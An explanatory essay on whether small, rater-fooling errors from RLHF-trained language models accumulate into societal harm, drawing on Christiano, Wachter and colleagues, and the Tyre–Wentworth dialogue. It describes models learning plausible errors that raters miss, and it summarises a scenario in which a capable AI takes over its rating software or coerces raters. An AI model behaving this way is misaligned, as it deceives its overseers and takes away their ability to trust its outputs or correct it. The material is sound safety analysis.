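# Whether many minor AI errors that fool human raters add up to serious harm to society

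## How a rated AI output can be wrong and still score well

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn patterns from an enormous body of text. Developers then adjust the models so that their answers suit the people who will use them. In much of this adjustment, people score or compare answers, and training makes the kind that scored well more common. But people may well like an answer that contains a mistake, especially if the mistake would take an hour to find, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to produce answers that look better than they are.

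Most of these flaws are small, and an embellished summary or an overconfident sentence rarely does much harm. But many people now rely on these systems for many tasks, and researchers disagree about how much harm the errors do in total. Some argue that small errors, repeated across so much use, can distort the figures that governments and companies use to make decisions. Others reply that people notice errors and correct them.

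### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's judgments (a reward model), score highly. A *rater* is anyone who supplies those judgments, whether a hired worker or a user who clicks a thumbs-up button. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control theory. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the procedure into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and adjusting the original model.

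Suppose a city's transport department publishes a forty-page report on its buses. The officials who wrote it mention that passenger complaints fell after a timetable change but give no percentage. A developer asks a model for a one-paragraph summary and gets two versions. In the first, complaints fell, and in the second they fell by 18 per cent, a figure that is not in the report. The model produced it because summaries of this kind usually contain a figure.

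A rater then compares the two summaries and picks the better one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how raters often answer on a five-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early work used eight points, but the developers still reduced each answer to which output won. The chosen output only has to beat the other one, so both may be wrong. If the rater prefers the second summary because it seems more informative, the record will include its win but not the rater's reason.

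Developers use many thousands of these records to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts raters' scores. Its predictions are then used in place of raters' scores to train the AI. The reward model learns to favor whatever features tend to appear in winning outputs. If raters like precise figures and seldom check them, it will give outputs with precise figures a higher score, whether or not the figures are true.

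The developers then adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher. In Casper and colleagues' formulation, they maximise the average of $\hat{r}(x) + \lambda$ over the model's outputs $x$, where $\hat{r}(x)$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is typically a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The developers usually repeat the whole process several times.

The same paper models the rater's feedback as $y = f(H, x, \epsilon)$, where the feedback $y$ depends on the human $H$, the output $x$ and random noise $\epsilon$. The bus service is not an input, so what really happened to complaints can affect the score only through what the rater already knows or looks up.

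RLHF is still a reasonable method despite these problems. People can often recognise a good answer even when they could not write one or define one in advance, and RLHF uses that ability.

### Why errors that nobody catches earn reward

The rater of the bus summaries has a few minutes for forty pages. Developers often pay raters by the item, which gives raters a reason to cut corners, as Casper and colleagues point out. Even a careful rater sometimes cannot find the error, because the display leaves out the information needed to spot it. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which raters judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The raters could not tell whether the hand had reached an object or was only blocking their view of it, and training produced a hand that did the latter. In one study that Casper and colleagues cite, people checking summaries missed over half of the critical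 errors even with no time limit.

Over many rounds, training makes implausible invented figures rarer and plausible ones more common. When the model writes that complaints fell by 97 per cent, the rater finds that odd, opens the report and marks the summary down. An invented fall of 18 per cent raises no suspicion, so the summary wins its comparison. The errors that remain are disproportionately those that raters do not catch. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue between two writers on AI risk, describes this as adverse selection for outputs that look good and are bad. One of the writers wonders whether it would help to have people score a fixed set of examples beforehand, so that the model never gets feedback from them directly. He soon concedes that this would only move the problem, since the model would then exploit the gaps in the reward model instead.

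This can happen without any intention to deceive. The model need not represent the figure as false or the rater as someone to fool. Insects become resistant to a pesticide in much the same way, without planning to.

RLHF may reduce the total number of errors a model makes while increasing the share that are hard to spot. Raters do catch errors, and they prefer true figures when they can recognise them, so the training removes many visible mistakes but spares hidden ones. This argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Simple arithmetic with assumed detection rates can show how strong the effect might be, and experiments with real raters can test whether it happens.

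A *rater-fooling output* is one that scores higher than it would if the rater knew all the relevant facts. A *minor error* is one that does too little harm on its own for most people to check for it, complain about it or act on it. The 18 per cent is both, but an error can be minor without fooling raters, or fool them without being minor. A summary that hides a fatal brake defect may fool a rater, and that error is not minor. A misspelt street name may be obvious to everybody and still stay in the text because nobody can be bothered to report it.

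A third term, *proxy*, means a measurable quantity used in place of what is wanted, as a police force may use reported crime in place of crime. The reward model's score is a proxy for how useful an answer is. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has a chapter on what happens when developers push such a score too hard. The score keeps climbing, while the real quality of the answers rises, peaks and then declines. A typical symptom is long, confident answers that score well but help no more than shorter ones. The model really does get better at what the reward model measures, but that was never quite the same as usefulness. Lambert regards the problem as unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is learned from data, though larger models and several reward models used together can lessen it.

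### How far training in 2026 still depends on human judgment

RLHF is now one of several methods. In mathematics and programming, a developer can often replace the rater with a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) rates these automatic checks as cheaper and less subjective than graded rewards, and finds grading most justified where no outside test can settle the matter, as with the quality of an explanation. Most of what makes a summary good can't be settled by an outside test either. A program could search the transport report for every number in the summary and catch the invented 18 per cent, but it would miss the error if the report gave 18 per cent for a different year.

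*JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for work that a program cannot check. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, and during training an AI model usually grades answers against it. In *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject, Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The criteria include giving exactly five artefacts, choosing each from a different culture, briefly explaining its significance, and using engaging language. None of the criteria he shows requires the artefacts to be real. His list is abbreviated, and a fuller one could easily include that requirement, but somebody has to think of it, and the grader has to be able to tell whether an artefact exists. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that this stage of training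 is robust to erroneous rewards, but acknowledges that rubrics have the drawback of depending strongly on the grader's quality.

AI graders have also taken over many of the plain comparisons between two answers. Lambert estimates that one human judgment costs between one and ten dollars or more, while an AI model's costs less than a cent, and he says AI feedback has become the default. He also gives a rule of thumb that human judgments are noisy but have little systematic bias, and AI judgments are the reverse. An AI grader checking the bus summary can read all forty pages every time, which no hurried rater will do. But where the rater misses a certain kind of mistake on some days and catches it on others, an AI grader with a blind spot will tend to miss it every time, and training can then steadily push the model toward making that mistake.

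People are still part of the process. According to Lambert, leading developers still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, although outsiders do not know how they balance it against AI feedback in their latest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, mentions crowd workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection", and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning. The system card also reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Ratings may not be the cause, but raters are known to favour confidence, and the finding comes from one of the strongest models of 2026.

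Any grader, human or not, that judges some point by appearance can select for errors it doesn't catch. This effect is weakest where a program can test the answer directly.

### Summing, compounding and shifting a proxy

Suppose the model goes into use and writes millions of summaries, some with errors like the 18 per cent figure. These errors could matter in at least three ways, which differ in how bad they can get.

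Minor errors could simply add up. If a million readers each lose one minute to a wrong figure, the total loss is about 16,700 hours. That loss is real, but it grows only in proportion to use, and so do the benefits. If each summary also saved its reader ten minutes, the errors would cancel a tenth of the gain. Addition alone is a reason to improve the product, but hardly a reason to fear for society, unless the losses fall on people who got none of the benefit.

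Errors *compound* when one becomes the input to later work. An official copies the 18 per cent into a budget forecast, and a consultant uses the forecast to build next year's timetable. The number now has a respectable source, so the people using it have little reason to check the original report. Imitation learning, the study of systems that learn by copying a teacher, has a known result about this kind of growth. Suppose that a system makes errors at a rate $\epsilon$ per step in situations that the teacher would have reached, and that each error can carry it into situations it has not seen. Lambert explains that the expected loss over $L$ steps can then grow as fast as $\epsilon L^2$. If the teacher corrects the system in the situations that it actually gets into, the bound drops to something like $\epsilon L$, which is roughly a hundred times smaller for a hundred steps. Lambert calls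 the result more of an analogy for language models, and it is a looser one for offices passing documents to each other, but it suggests that checking along the way matters a lot.

The remaining possibility is that errors shift a proxy that an institution uses to make decisions. A city council cannot ride every bus, so it tracks the number of recorded complaints. Suppose the transport department starts using a model to sort and summarise complaint letters, and the model tends to drop vague or rambling grievances because its raters liked tidy summaries. Recorded complaints fall, so the council concludes that the buses have improved and cuts the budget for inspections. No single omission mattered to anyone, but together they lowered the figure because they were all in the same direction; errors in both directions would largely have cancelled out. The council's decision may do far more harm than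 all the omissions combined. The mistake is also hard for the council to notice, because it judges the buses by the complaint figure. Paul Christiano's account of how AI could fail society gradually is mostly about proxies of this kind.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* is mostly about a separate, more dramatic worry, that a very capable AI system might come to pursue high ratings as a goal and seize control of whatever produces them. In the dialogue's examples, such a system takes over the rating software and fills the database with approvals, or locks the raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button for them. To do this, the system would need that goal, an accurate picture of how its ratings are produced, and the power to interfere with them. The problem with the bus summaries requires none of these, so someone can worry about the council's complaint figures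 without believing the takeover story, or worry about a takeover without worrying about the figures.

Early in the dialogue, the more sceptical participant asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. The reply is that a model is fine if it is only slightly wrong everywhere, and that the danger lies where human ratings are very far from what people want. That answer helps with the seizure story but less with minor errors, where the ratings are by definition only a little off. Whether those errors remain cosmetic or become dangerous in the aggregate depends largely on whether they lean in one direction and whether people repair them faster than new ones arrive.

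## The argument that minor errors add up to serious harm

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, made an influential version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Part I describes a slow failure in which society gets steadily better at reaching goals it can measure and gradually loses its ability to pursue the others. Christiano doubts that an AI catastrophe would begin with a malicious system suddenly overpowering everyone. Part II is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which is closer to the takeover stories than to harm from minor errors.

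### Goals that are easy to measure

In Christiano's first example, a campaigner who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. A friend who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote can't use trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the advice was good, so the friend has to understand the question. Christiano draws the same contrast between persuading someone and helping them find out what is true, between lowering reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising a person's reported life satisfaction and helping them live a good life.

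In each pair, the measurable goal was already easier to pursue. Christiano thinks machine learning will widen the gap because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever ones improve the measured result. He gives four examples of where this could lead.

| Who | What improves on paper | How it improves in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | Profit, as a measure of value to consumers | Manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft |
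| Investors who want to do some good | Their belief that they are having an impact | Advisers who manipulate them into believing it |
| Law enforcement | Fewer complaints and a greater reported sense of security | Hiding failures, suppressing complaints, coercing citizens |
| Legislators | The appearance of solving real problems | Convincing narratives, and a public less able to see the problems |

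These endings are far worse than a minor error, but a police force would be unlikely to go from honest statistics to coercion in one step. It might first adopt a longer complaint form, then an automatic reply that leaves most people satisfied enough to give up. Each change would lower the complaint figure a little, and few people would object to any one.

Christiano concedes that people will cope for a while by recognising the problems, choosing better proxies and restricting the worst abuses. He expects this to stop working as the whole system grows more complex, because designing a good proxy becomes too hard for people to reason through. They then leave the design to trial and error too, which again needs something easy to measure. Suppose the city council stops trusting complaint counts and has an AI system design a better measure of bus quality. If the test of the system's proposals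 is whether councillors like them, the original problem recurs in the choice of measure. Eventually, Christiano writes, millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against any large attempt to fix the problems.

He also doubts that there would be a clear moment of alarm. People really would get richer for a time, and well-informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether things were going well. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

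An old story about a Soviet nail factory, possibly apocryphal, shows the early part of this process. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, retells it in *The Plan* (2023). Planners judged the factory by the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of useless thumbtacks. When they switched to weight, it made big useless lumps of metal. The first repair failed, but the planners could see the lumps and try again. Christiano fears a time when the people in charge no longer see what the factory makes, only reports about it.

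He wrote his essay more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. It contains no data and no estimate of how quickly any of this would happen, so it is best read as a description of how correction could fail.

### Careless speech

In Christiano's examples, people lose sight of what is happening largely because others manipulate them or hide information. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute, in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), describe how this could happen without anyone trying to mislead people, through what they call *careless speech*.

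Text counts as careless speech if a model produces it in reply to a factual prompt, presents it as authoritative or correct, and makes at least one of several errors or omissions. The text may include a false or invented fact, rely on a single school of thought, leave out vital context, give no sign of uncertainty, cite nothing, cite sources that don't support it, or summarise a source inaccurately. In one of the three researchers' examples, ChatGPT wrote a short biography of one of them and got the birthplace wrong. The invented 18 per cent fall in bus complaints would also qualify.

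Careless speech is broader than *hallucination*, the usual word for content that a model makes up. Suppose complaints did fall by 18 per cent, but only because the transport department closed its telephone line. A summary that gave the figure but omitted the reason would mislead without making anything up. Careless speech also differs from disinformation, which is meant to mislead. Wachter and colleagues presume that developers don't want to undermine public debate. They also considered the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit", for speech that is indifferent to truth, but decided that it doesn't quite fit because developers train their models partly for accuracy.

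Wachter and colleagues consider subtle inaccuracies a greater risk than obvious hallucinations because subtle ones can convince experts as well as everyone else. Training can remove much of the most blatant falsehood, such as Holocaust denial, but it is less effective against mistakes that only a specialist would notice, and the reader may not be a specialist.

The harm is hard to measure because so little of it falls on any one person. A reader who believes a wrong birthplace suffers what the paper calls the harm of being misinformed, which is real but usually slight. The larger harm is to shared knowledge, and it appears over years as people repeat the mistakes and developers train new models on text that contains them. No identifiable victim can claim specific damages for this harm, so laws written for defamation or physical injury mostly don't cover it. Researchers also have no comparable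 society without language models to use as a baseline.

A harm that nobody can measure is hard to rule out, but the difficulty of measuring it is not evidence that it is large. The definition of careless speech also covers accurate answers that lack a reference, so a count of careless speech would be higher than a count of errors. The three researchers accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether a given output qualifies.

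They propose a legal duty on providers of general-purpose models, and of commercial products built on them, to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to use open, democratic processes to align their models with a representative range of reliable sources.

### The argument in five premises

Neither Christiano nor Wachter and colleagues number their steps, but their claims combine into roughly this argument:

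1. AI systems trained on approval make many minor errors that their readers don't catch.
2. These errors tend to lean in the same direction.
3. They get into the figures and records that institutions use to make decisions.
4. Institutions that act on those figures and records do serious harm.
5. New errors arrive faster than people correct them.

Few people dispute that models make errors that readers miss. Wachter and colleagues point to experiments in which raters preferred assertive answers and answers that matched what they already believed. Their own examples come from systems of 2023 and early 2024. Newer systems may err less often, but wider use could still raise the total number of errors. If the error rate halved while use quadrupled, there would be twice as many errors. But a figure that a department compiles from AI summaries depends on the share of summaries that are wrong, which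 would have halved. Growth in use matters here mainly because it brings AI text into more of the figures that people rely on.

The way models learn gives some support to the claim that errors lean one way. Tyre and Wentworth's dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* starts from a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors and that a model that learns faithfully from their ratings will learn those errors too. Wachter and colleagues add that models favour statements that appear often in their training data, so majority accounts tend to crowd out minority ones.

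A biased model does not necessarily bias any particular figure, however. If a model's answers flatter its users, the transport department will read that the buses are better and the passengers' association will read that they are worse. If a newspaper averaged the two accounts, much of the bias would cancel out. The council's complaint figure comes from the department alone, so the flattery would push that figure in one direction.

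Variety also helps. Kurth-Nelson (2024), in a commentary on why proxies fail, argues that a diverse and changing pool of agents makes the failure less severe. If ten cities used ten unrelated models, the models would have different blind spots, and their errors would partly average out in a national total. This averaging works less well when the cities buy from the same two or three developers, whose models learned from similar text by similar methods.

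Minor errors could get into official figures without anyone trying to manipulate them. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) distinguishes cases where an agent tampers with the link between a measure and its goal from cases where an outside change alters that link. A police force that suppresses complaints is tampering, while the transport department that installs a new letter-sorting tool only to save time is making an outside change. A rule against manipulating statistics would therefore help with the police force but not with errors from the sorting tool.

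Most AI text never affects an official figure, and a small error in a recipe spoils only one dinner. The records at risk are those that many people consult and few check. Wachter and colleagues give the example of the Scots-language edition of Wikipedia. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote much of it by looking up words one at a time in a dictionary and keeping English sentence structure. Few people visited the pages, so hardly anybody objected, and the site came to give the impression that Scots was English in a funny accent. When the researchers later asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots, it wrote in much the same way. ChatGPT may have learned this elsewhere, and AI didn't cause the original mistakes. Still, each wrong word was trivial, all of them gave the same false impression, and they appeared in a reference work that developers use for training.

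The harm depends on what other information decision-makers have. Councillors who read a false complaint figure also hear from drivers, residents and the local newspaper. If they all say the buses are worse, a sensible council will doubt the figure. A wrong number does the most damage when nobody has another source of information about what it measures, as with a rare side effect of a drug. Even then, slightly worse decisions in many places would waste money and cause inconvenience. The argument needs a further step to get from there to the loss of control that Christiano describes.

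### Slightly wrong everywhere or badly wrong somewhere

Eli Tyre, the sceptic in the dialogue, had a similar doubt. He asked why a slightly wrong reward model should be catastrophic, and Wentworth answered that the danger lies only where ratings are far off.

In *The Plan*, Wentworth says that if a measure is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, whoever maximises it ends up within $2\epsilon$ of the best possible result. Suppose the council chooses among several timetables by a satisfaction score out of 100 that is always within two points of the truth. The score might be two points too high for the timetable it picks and two points too low for the best one, so the council loses at most four points, however many timetables it compares. The nail factory's measure had no such limit on its error, because a pile of thumbtacks scored very well and was worth almost nothing.

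Tyre wasn't fully persuaded. At twenty he had started tracking how many pages he read a day, and he drifted towards lighter books. The measure seemed to him imperfect in ordinary use, without any strange situation that made it suddenly break down. In one of Wentworth's everyday examples, he estimates that queues take up 95 per cent of a day at a theme park but about 30 per cent of his memory of it, so a rating given afterwards is a poor guide to how the day felt. He suspects that the modern economy, by catering to ratings and expectations like these, has made most people visibly well off without making them very happy, though he says this much pressure on ratings wouldn't necessarily lead to human extinction.

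*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which a heavily used metric can fail, and two fit this disagreement. In the *regressional* kind, as *A Model of Goodhart's Law* defines it, optimizing for a proxy also optimizes for the difference between the proxy and the goal. This is roughly what happened to Tyre's reading. In the *extremal* kind, the relationship between proxy and goal breaks down at extreme values, as with the thumbtacks. Wentworth's main worry is extremal. He imagines a powerful system searching so widely for high ratings that it finds cases where ratings are unrelated to what humans want.

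Wentworth's answer to Tyre therefore supports a different danger from the one in the five premises. If every summary is only slightly off, his own limit implies that each decision based on them is only slightly worse than it could have been. The losses then add up in proportion to the benefits. For the total to become dangerous, the inaccuracy would have to grow, from two points this year to five and then ten as officials build new scores on top of old ones, and nothing Wentworth says to Tyre shows that it would.

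Near the start of the dialogue, Tyre connects the selection of errors that raters miss with the world of Christiano's Part I, where the metrics look great but the reality is hollow. Wentworth replies that this is a lethal problem, though not quite the one Yudkowsky had in mind. They then turn to the takeover worry, so Wentworth endorses something close to the aggregate argument without arguing for it.

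The two dangers can overlap. Suppose one complaint letter in twenty is a long, rambling one from an elderly passenger, and the sorting tool drops 40 per cent of these letters and no others. The total is only 2 per cent too low, which looks like a small error everywhere. But the figure may be badly wrong for the routes that elderly passengers use, and a council looking for savings could well cut those routes. Wentworth's limit depends on the measure being roughly right everywhere, and an average error of 2 per cent does not guarantee that.

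### When institutions need people less

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues took up Christiano's slower kind of failure in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people tolerably well partly because they couldn't run without them. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to keep those citizens healthy and educated. That reason would weaken if most of its revenue came from automated companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar incentives to weaken wherever AI replaces human work and thought, along with deliberate controls such as voting and consumer choice. Losses in one area can then cause losses in another, since companies can use economic power to shape politics and culture.

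This adds a reason correction might fail that has little to do with whether people notice the errors. In Christiano's account, human reasoning gradually becomes unable to compete with manipulation that keeps improving through trial and error. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people might fully understand what has gone wrong but lack the leverage to change it. A bus passenger who spots the false complaint figure can write to the council, but her letter counts for more if the council needs her fare, her vote or her labour.

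The argument doesn't depend on errors, because the council could ignore the passengers even if every figure it received were accurate. The argument therefore gives little support to the claims that AI errors are numerous, skew in one direction and get into official figures. It is relevant to whether people could still force a correction, but only in a future where AI has replaced far more human work than it has so far.

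### Whether errors arrive faster than people correct them

The rest of the argument depends most on the premise that the errors go uncorrected. Even if errors were numerous, leaned in one direction and reached decision-makers, the damage would stay modest if someone corrected them soon enough. Without correction, even a slight lean could grow as people build on it.

The main reason to expect errors to build up faster than people correct them is that, as Wachter and colleagues observe, generating text is quick and cheap, while finding the mistakes in it takes expertise, time and willingness. Suppose the transport department's model writes 400 summaries a week and one in ten contains a mistake. A full-time checker who needs an hour for each summary gets through 40 of them and finds about four mistakes. The other 36 stay in the files, and after fifty weeks there are 1,800. A second checker would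 find only about four more a week.

But most of those 1,800 mistakes are in documents that nobody will open again. The council needs a sound complaint figure, which takes much less work than repairing every summary. If the checker picks her 40 summaries at random each week, after ten weeks she will have read 400, enough to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. She can also see which way the errors lean, so the council can adjust its figure. Because the errors lean the same way, they don't cancel out, but their effect is easier to estimate from a sample. The shared pattern also means the developer can retrain the model once and prevent the same mistake in every office that uses it, although the old summaries will still be wrong.

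The premise holds only if this kind of checking fails too. The checker may miss the errors for the same reasons the raters did, though she has a better chance with an hour and the original letters. The department may prefer not to pay for an audit that makes its buses look worse. Or evidence of the errors may arrive too slowly. Tom Reed, a podcast host, makes a related point about AI systems that build their own successors. He thinks that an isolated data centre full of brilliant AI researchers would run short of signals from the real world, and that its apparent progress would amount to a "Goodhart Singularity". Reed concludes that superintelligence would not follow quickly, which is a separate question from harm to society, but any institution could face the shortage he describes. The council has evidence of a missing bus the same morning, but the faults in a new way of teaching children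 to read may take ten years to appear.

Christiano's prediction goes further than any of these. He expects such checks to work at first but then become too complicated for people to carry out, so people will automate the checking and judge it by a separate metric. In the bus department, the checker would then read a model's summary of the audit instead of passengers' letters.

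## The reply that errors are noticed and corrected

Christiano's critics doubt that checking would break down in this way. When people adopted powerful new methods in the past, they usually noticed where a method gave bad results and stopped using it there. If they do the same with AI, its errors will do some harm but won't build up for long.

### The vinegar diet

In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to choose quantities that make some total as large or as small as possible within fixed limits. He later used it to plan his own meals. He collected data on foods, set up the calculation carefully, and told his wife to serve whatever diet the computer produced. The first result included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list, and the next result included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more tries he settled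 for a common-sense diet.

An early critic of Christiano's essay argues that when people get a new method, they try it on everything, quickly notice where it fails, and keep it for the problems it can solve. The critic cites computers as a precedent. Someone in 1950 might have feared that algorithms would crowd out love, honour and justice because no computer could calculate them. In the critic's view, people went on to use computers mostly for things they wanted done, and they still value love, honour and justice.

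One commenter answered that Dantzig's algorithm only gave advice. He could read the menu before he ate anything, whereas a system that acts by itself may do damage before anyone checks. That difference matters more now than it did then. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes AI agents that navigate the internet independently and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. The commenter also expected the mistakes of modern systems to be subtler. An error like 500 gallons of vinegar was easy to notice, but Dantzig might have eaten a sensible-looking diet slightly short of one vitamin for months.

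These answers weaken the precedent but do not refute it. Computers have posted bank transactions automatically for decades, and banking has survived their mistakes, including some subtle ones. One reason is that customers and auditors keep their own records and can compare them with the bank's. The city council has no second record of the complaint letters that its sorting tool dropped, so Dantzig's experience is a better guide to the bank than to the council.

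Another commenter defended Christiano by reading him as describing a world in which AI does most of the economy's work, perhaps more than 90 per cent, and thought there was hardly any precedent for that. But if the trouble starts only at that point, Christiano's essay gives little reason to worry about errors in today's bus summaries.

### No sign of trouble by 2019

The same critic saw no evidence of the process at the end of the 2010s, although companies were already using a lot of machine learning and a gradual failure should have shown some signs by then.

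Commenters replied that AI still had a very small effect on the economy, so there was little to see, and that complaints about unfair classifiers might be an early sign, since nobody can measure fairness directly. Someone else pointed to social media feeds that maximise clicks, although their effects on users are disputed. None of this is strong evidence. A classifier can be unfair because its training data were unfair, even if nobody optimised a proxy too hard.

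In a later exchange about whether developers can keep fixing AI systems as problems appear, Wentworth asked what result would show them that this cycle of testing and fixing had already failed. He argued that when it fails, it is usually because nobody sees the problem, so nobody works on it. Raters may share a false belief with the public and reward a model for repeating it. They may like detailed citations but lack the time to check them. They may prefer a plan that works well at first but does terrible harm decades later, as leaded petrol did. If researchers then judge the model by asking more people to rate its answers, the new raters will probably miss the same problems.

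A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and researchers need a better standard than the original ratings. They could give experts the full transport report and several hours to check summaries that raters had approved in minutes. The critic wrote before ChatGPT existed, when few people had used a model trained on human ratings. Hundreds of millions have used one since, and researchers have to settle the question by measuring these newer systems.

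### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Errors in human ratings would need less correcting if models could learn well despite them. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (Davis, 2024) presents this possibility in a dialogue between Simplicia, who is hopeful about AI, and Doomimir, who expects it to kill everyone. Simplicia cites experiments with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network can learn to read the digits well from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is still slightly more common than any single wrong one. She asks why biased human ratings should cause anything worse than a small loss of quality.

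The network can do this because random mistakes are spread across the wrong answers. Take an image of a 3 with one correct label and twenty labels drawn at random from the ten digits. On average, it will have three "3" labels and two for each of the other digits. The count will differ by chance for some images, but across thousands of them "3" is the most common label, and the network learns to answer "3".

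Raters often make the same mistakes, which is Yudkowsky's point in the passage about regular, predictable errors. If each rater has a 60 per cent chance of preferring the bus summary with the invented figure, a majority of 101 raters will prefer it about 98 per cent of the time. When raters share a mistake like this, collecting more ratings makes the wrong choice more likely.

In the discussion of the dialogue, another participant pointed out that the digit experiments had also included mistakes biased towards particular wrong answers, and that the networks still did well. Wentworth replied that the correct label had remained the most common one in those tests. When the leading wrong label became as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90 per cent to about 50 per cent. He didn't think the experiment was very relevant either way.

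Still, Simplicia's argument holds for most questions about a summary, such as whether it is readable and on the right subject. Most raters will answer these correctly, and training can ignore the minority who are wrong. The argument fails on questions where most raters make the same mistake, so a model could be very good overall but unreliable on those questions. The reply works only if such questions are few or unimportant.

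The participants also argued over an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained strong models on labels from a weaker one. By Wentworth's rough estimate for one set of language tasks, the weak model got 40 per cent of questions wrong and the strong model repeated about 70 per cent of those mistakes. The strong model therefore repeated mistakes on 28 per cent of all questions and made its own on only 6 per cent. But questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another, so the strong model would have got some of that 28 per cent wrong even with perfect labels. Larger strong models also repeated fewer of the weak model's mistakes. A strong model seems able to correct some of the weak model's errors by itself, but the participants disagree about how many.

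### Clever agents and their employers

Economists have long studied what happens when one person, the *principal*, pays another, the *agent*, to act for them. An agent who knows things the principal can't see may be able to earn more than the job would otherwise pay, and economists call the extra an *agency rent*. The principal may also get less of what they wanted. An AI system that works for a city council resembles such an agent. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) argues that research on agents does not support Christiano's fears.

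Hanson expects losses of this kind to grow roughly in line with the work people do through agents and the value they get from it. People would end up worse off only if the losses grew faster than the gains. He knows of no research finding that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else being equal. Economists usually assume perfectly rational agents, and their models still produce modest rents. He suspects that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better with clever advisers. In his view, anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show why.

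Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the usual models make the principal perfectly rational as well. A perfectly rational council would never hand over work if it expected to end up worse off, so these models can't describe a council that makes that mistake. Hanson answered that economists have some models with less rational principals, and that these don't show huge rents.

For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched widely, questioned several specialists, and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also report that results depend heavily on the details of each model. They conclude that the research doesn't contradict Christiano's story but provides little information about it. Christiano told them that he didn't expect unusually high rents, but he thinks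 ordinary rents would accumulate until AI systems had more influence over the future than people do.

Carlier and Davidson point out that competition could keep the rents low, because copying an AI system is much easier than training another human worker. Harder tasks and weaker monitoring would raise them. For minor errors, competition helps only if buyers can tell which product makes fewer of them. If they can't, the vendor whose summaries read best will win the contract, so competition will reward the same things the hurried rater did.

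Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, thinks that nobody can count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. Most models of agency assume that somebody enforces the contract. Carlier and Davidson respond that if people couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, they would soon realise this and stop using them. This is plausible for flagrant breaches, but less so when a system drops one complaint letter in fifty, because the council can't object to a breach it doesn't know about.

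Christiano answered the story of the young monarch with one about a neighboring kingdom. Once its ruler hires much cleverer advisers, the child has to keep up, and competition between the kingdoms becomes too complicated for a child to follow. Each new adviser may be an improvement, but the child understands less and less of what the advisers do. Hanson asked for a concrete model in which both rulers end up worse off, and Christiano's reply is only a story. Still, it describes how someone could lose the ability to check their agents without ever making a bad choice.

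Hanson's argument is strongest against errors that simply add up. Anyone who expects serious harm has to show that the errors compound or shift a proxy.

### Slower and more expensive checks

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised another reason for optimism in an exchange with Christiano. Developers need so many ratings for training that each one has to be cheap, but people can study a system far more carefully once it is in use. One participant in the exchange guessed that such an evaluation might cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a single training judgment. If a rater takes five minutes to judge a bus summary, that would allow about 80 to 830 hours for the later evaluation. Ngo expects whole academic disciplines to spend years studying the effects of the most powerful systems.

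A model trained on five-minute ratings has not been trained to fool a research team that rides the buses for a year, so the team should find faults the raters missed.

Christiano replied that developers will also use the expensive checks to choose between systems. They will keep only the ones that look good after a year, which can favour systems whose faults take longer than that to appear. Ngo thinks this pressure is weak because each round is so slow that a developer can run only a few before the technology changes. He seems right about this, at least where the check is thorough and developers don't turn it into another training signal.

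For minor errors, the larger difficulty may be which systems get checked. Researchers will naturally study the most powerful systems and the most dramatic effects, and few universities will send a team to study bus service in a medium-sized town. But if 500 towns use the same sorting tool, a careful study in one of them could expose the fault for all of them.

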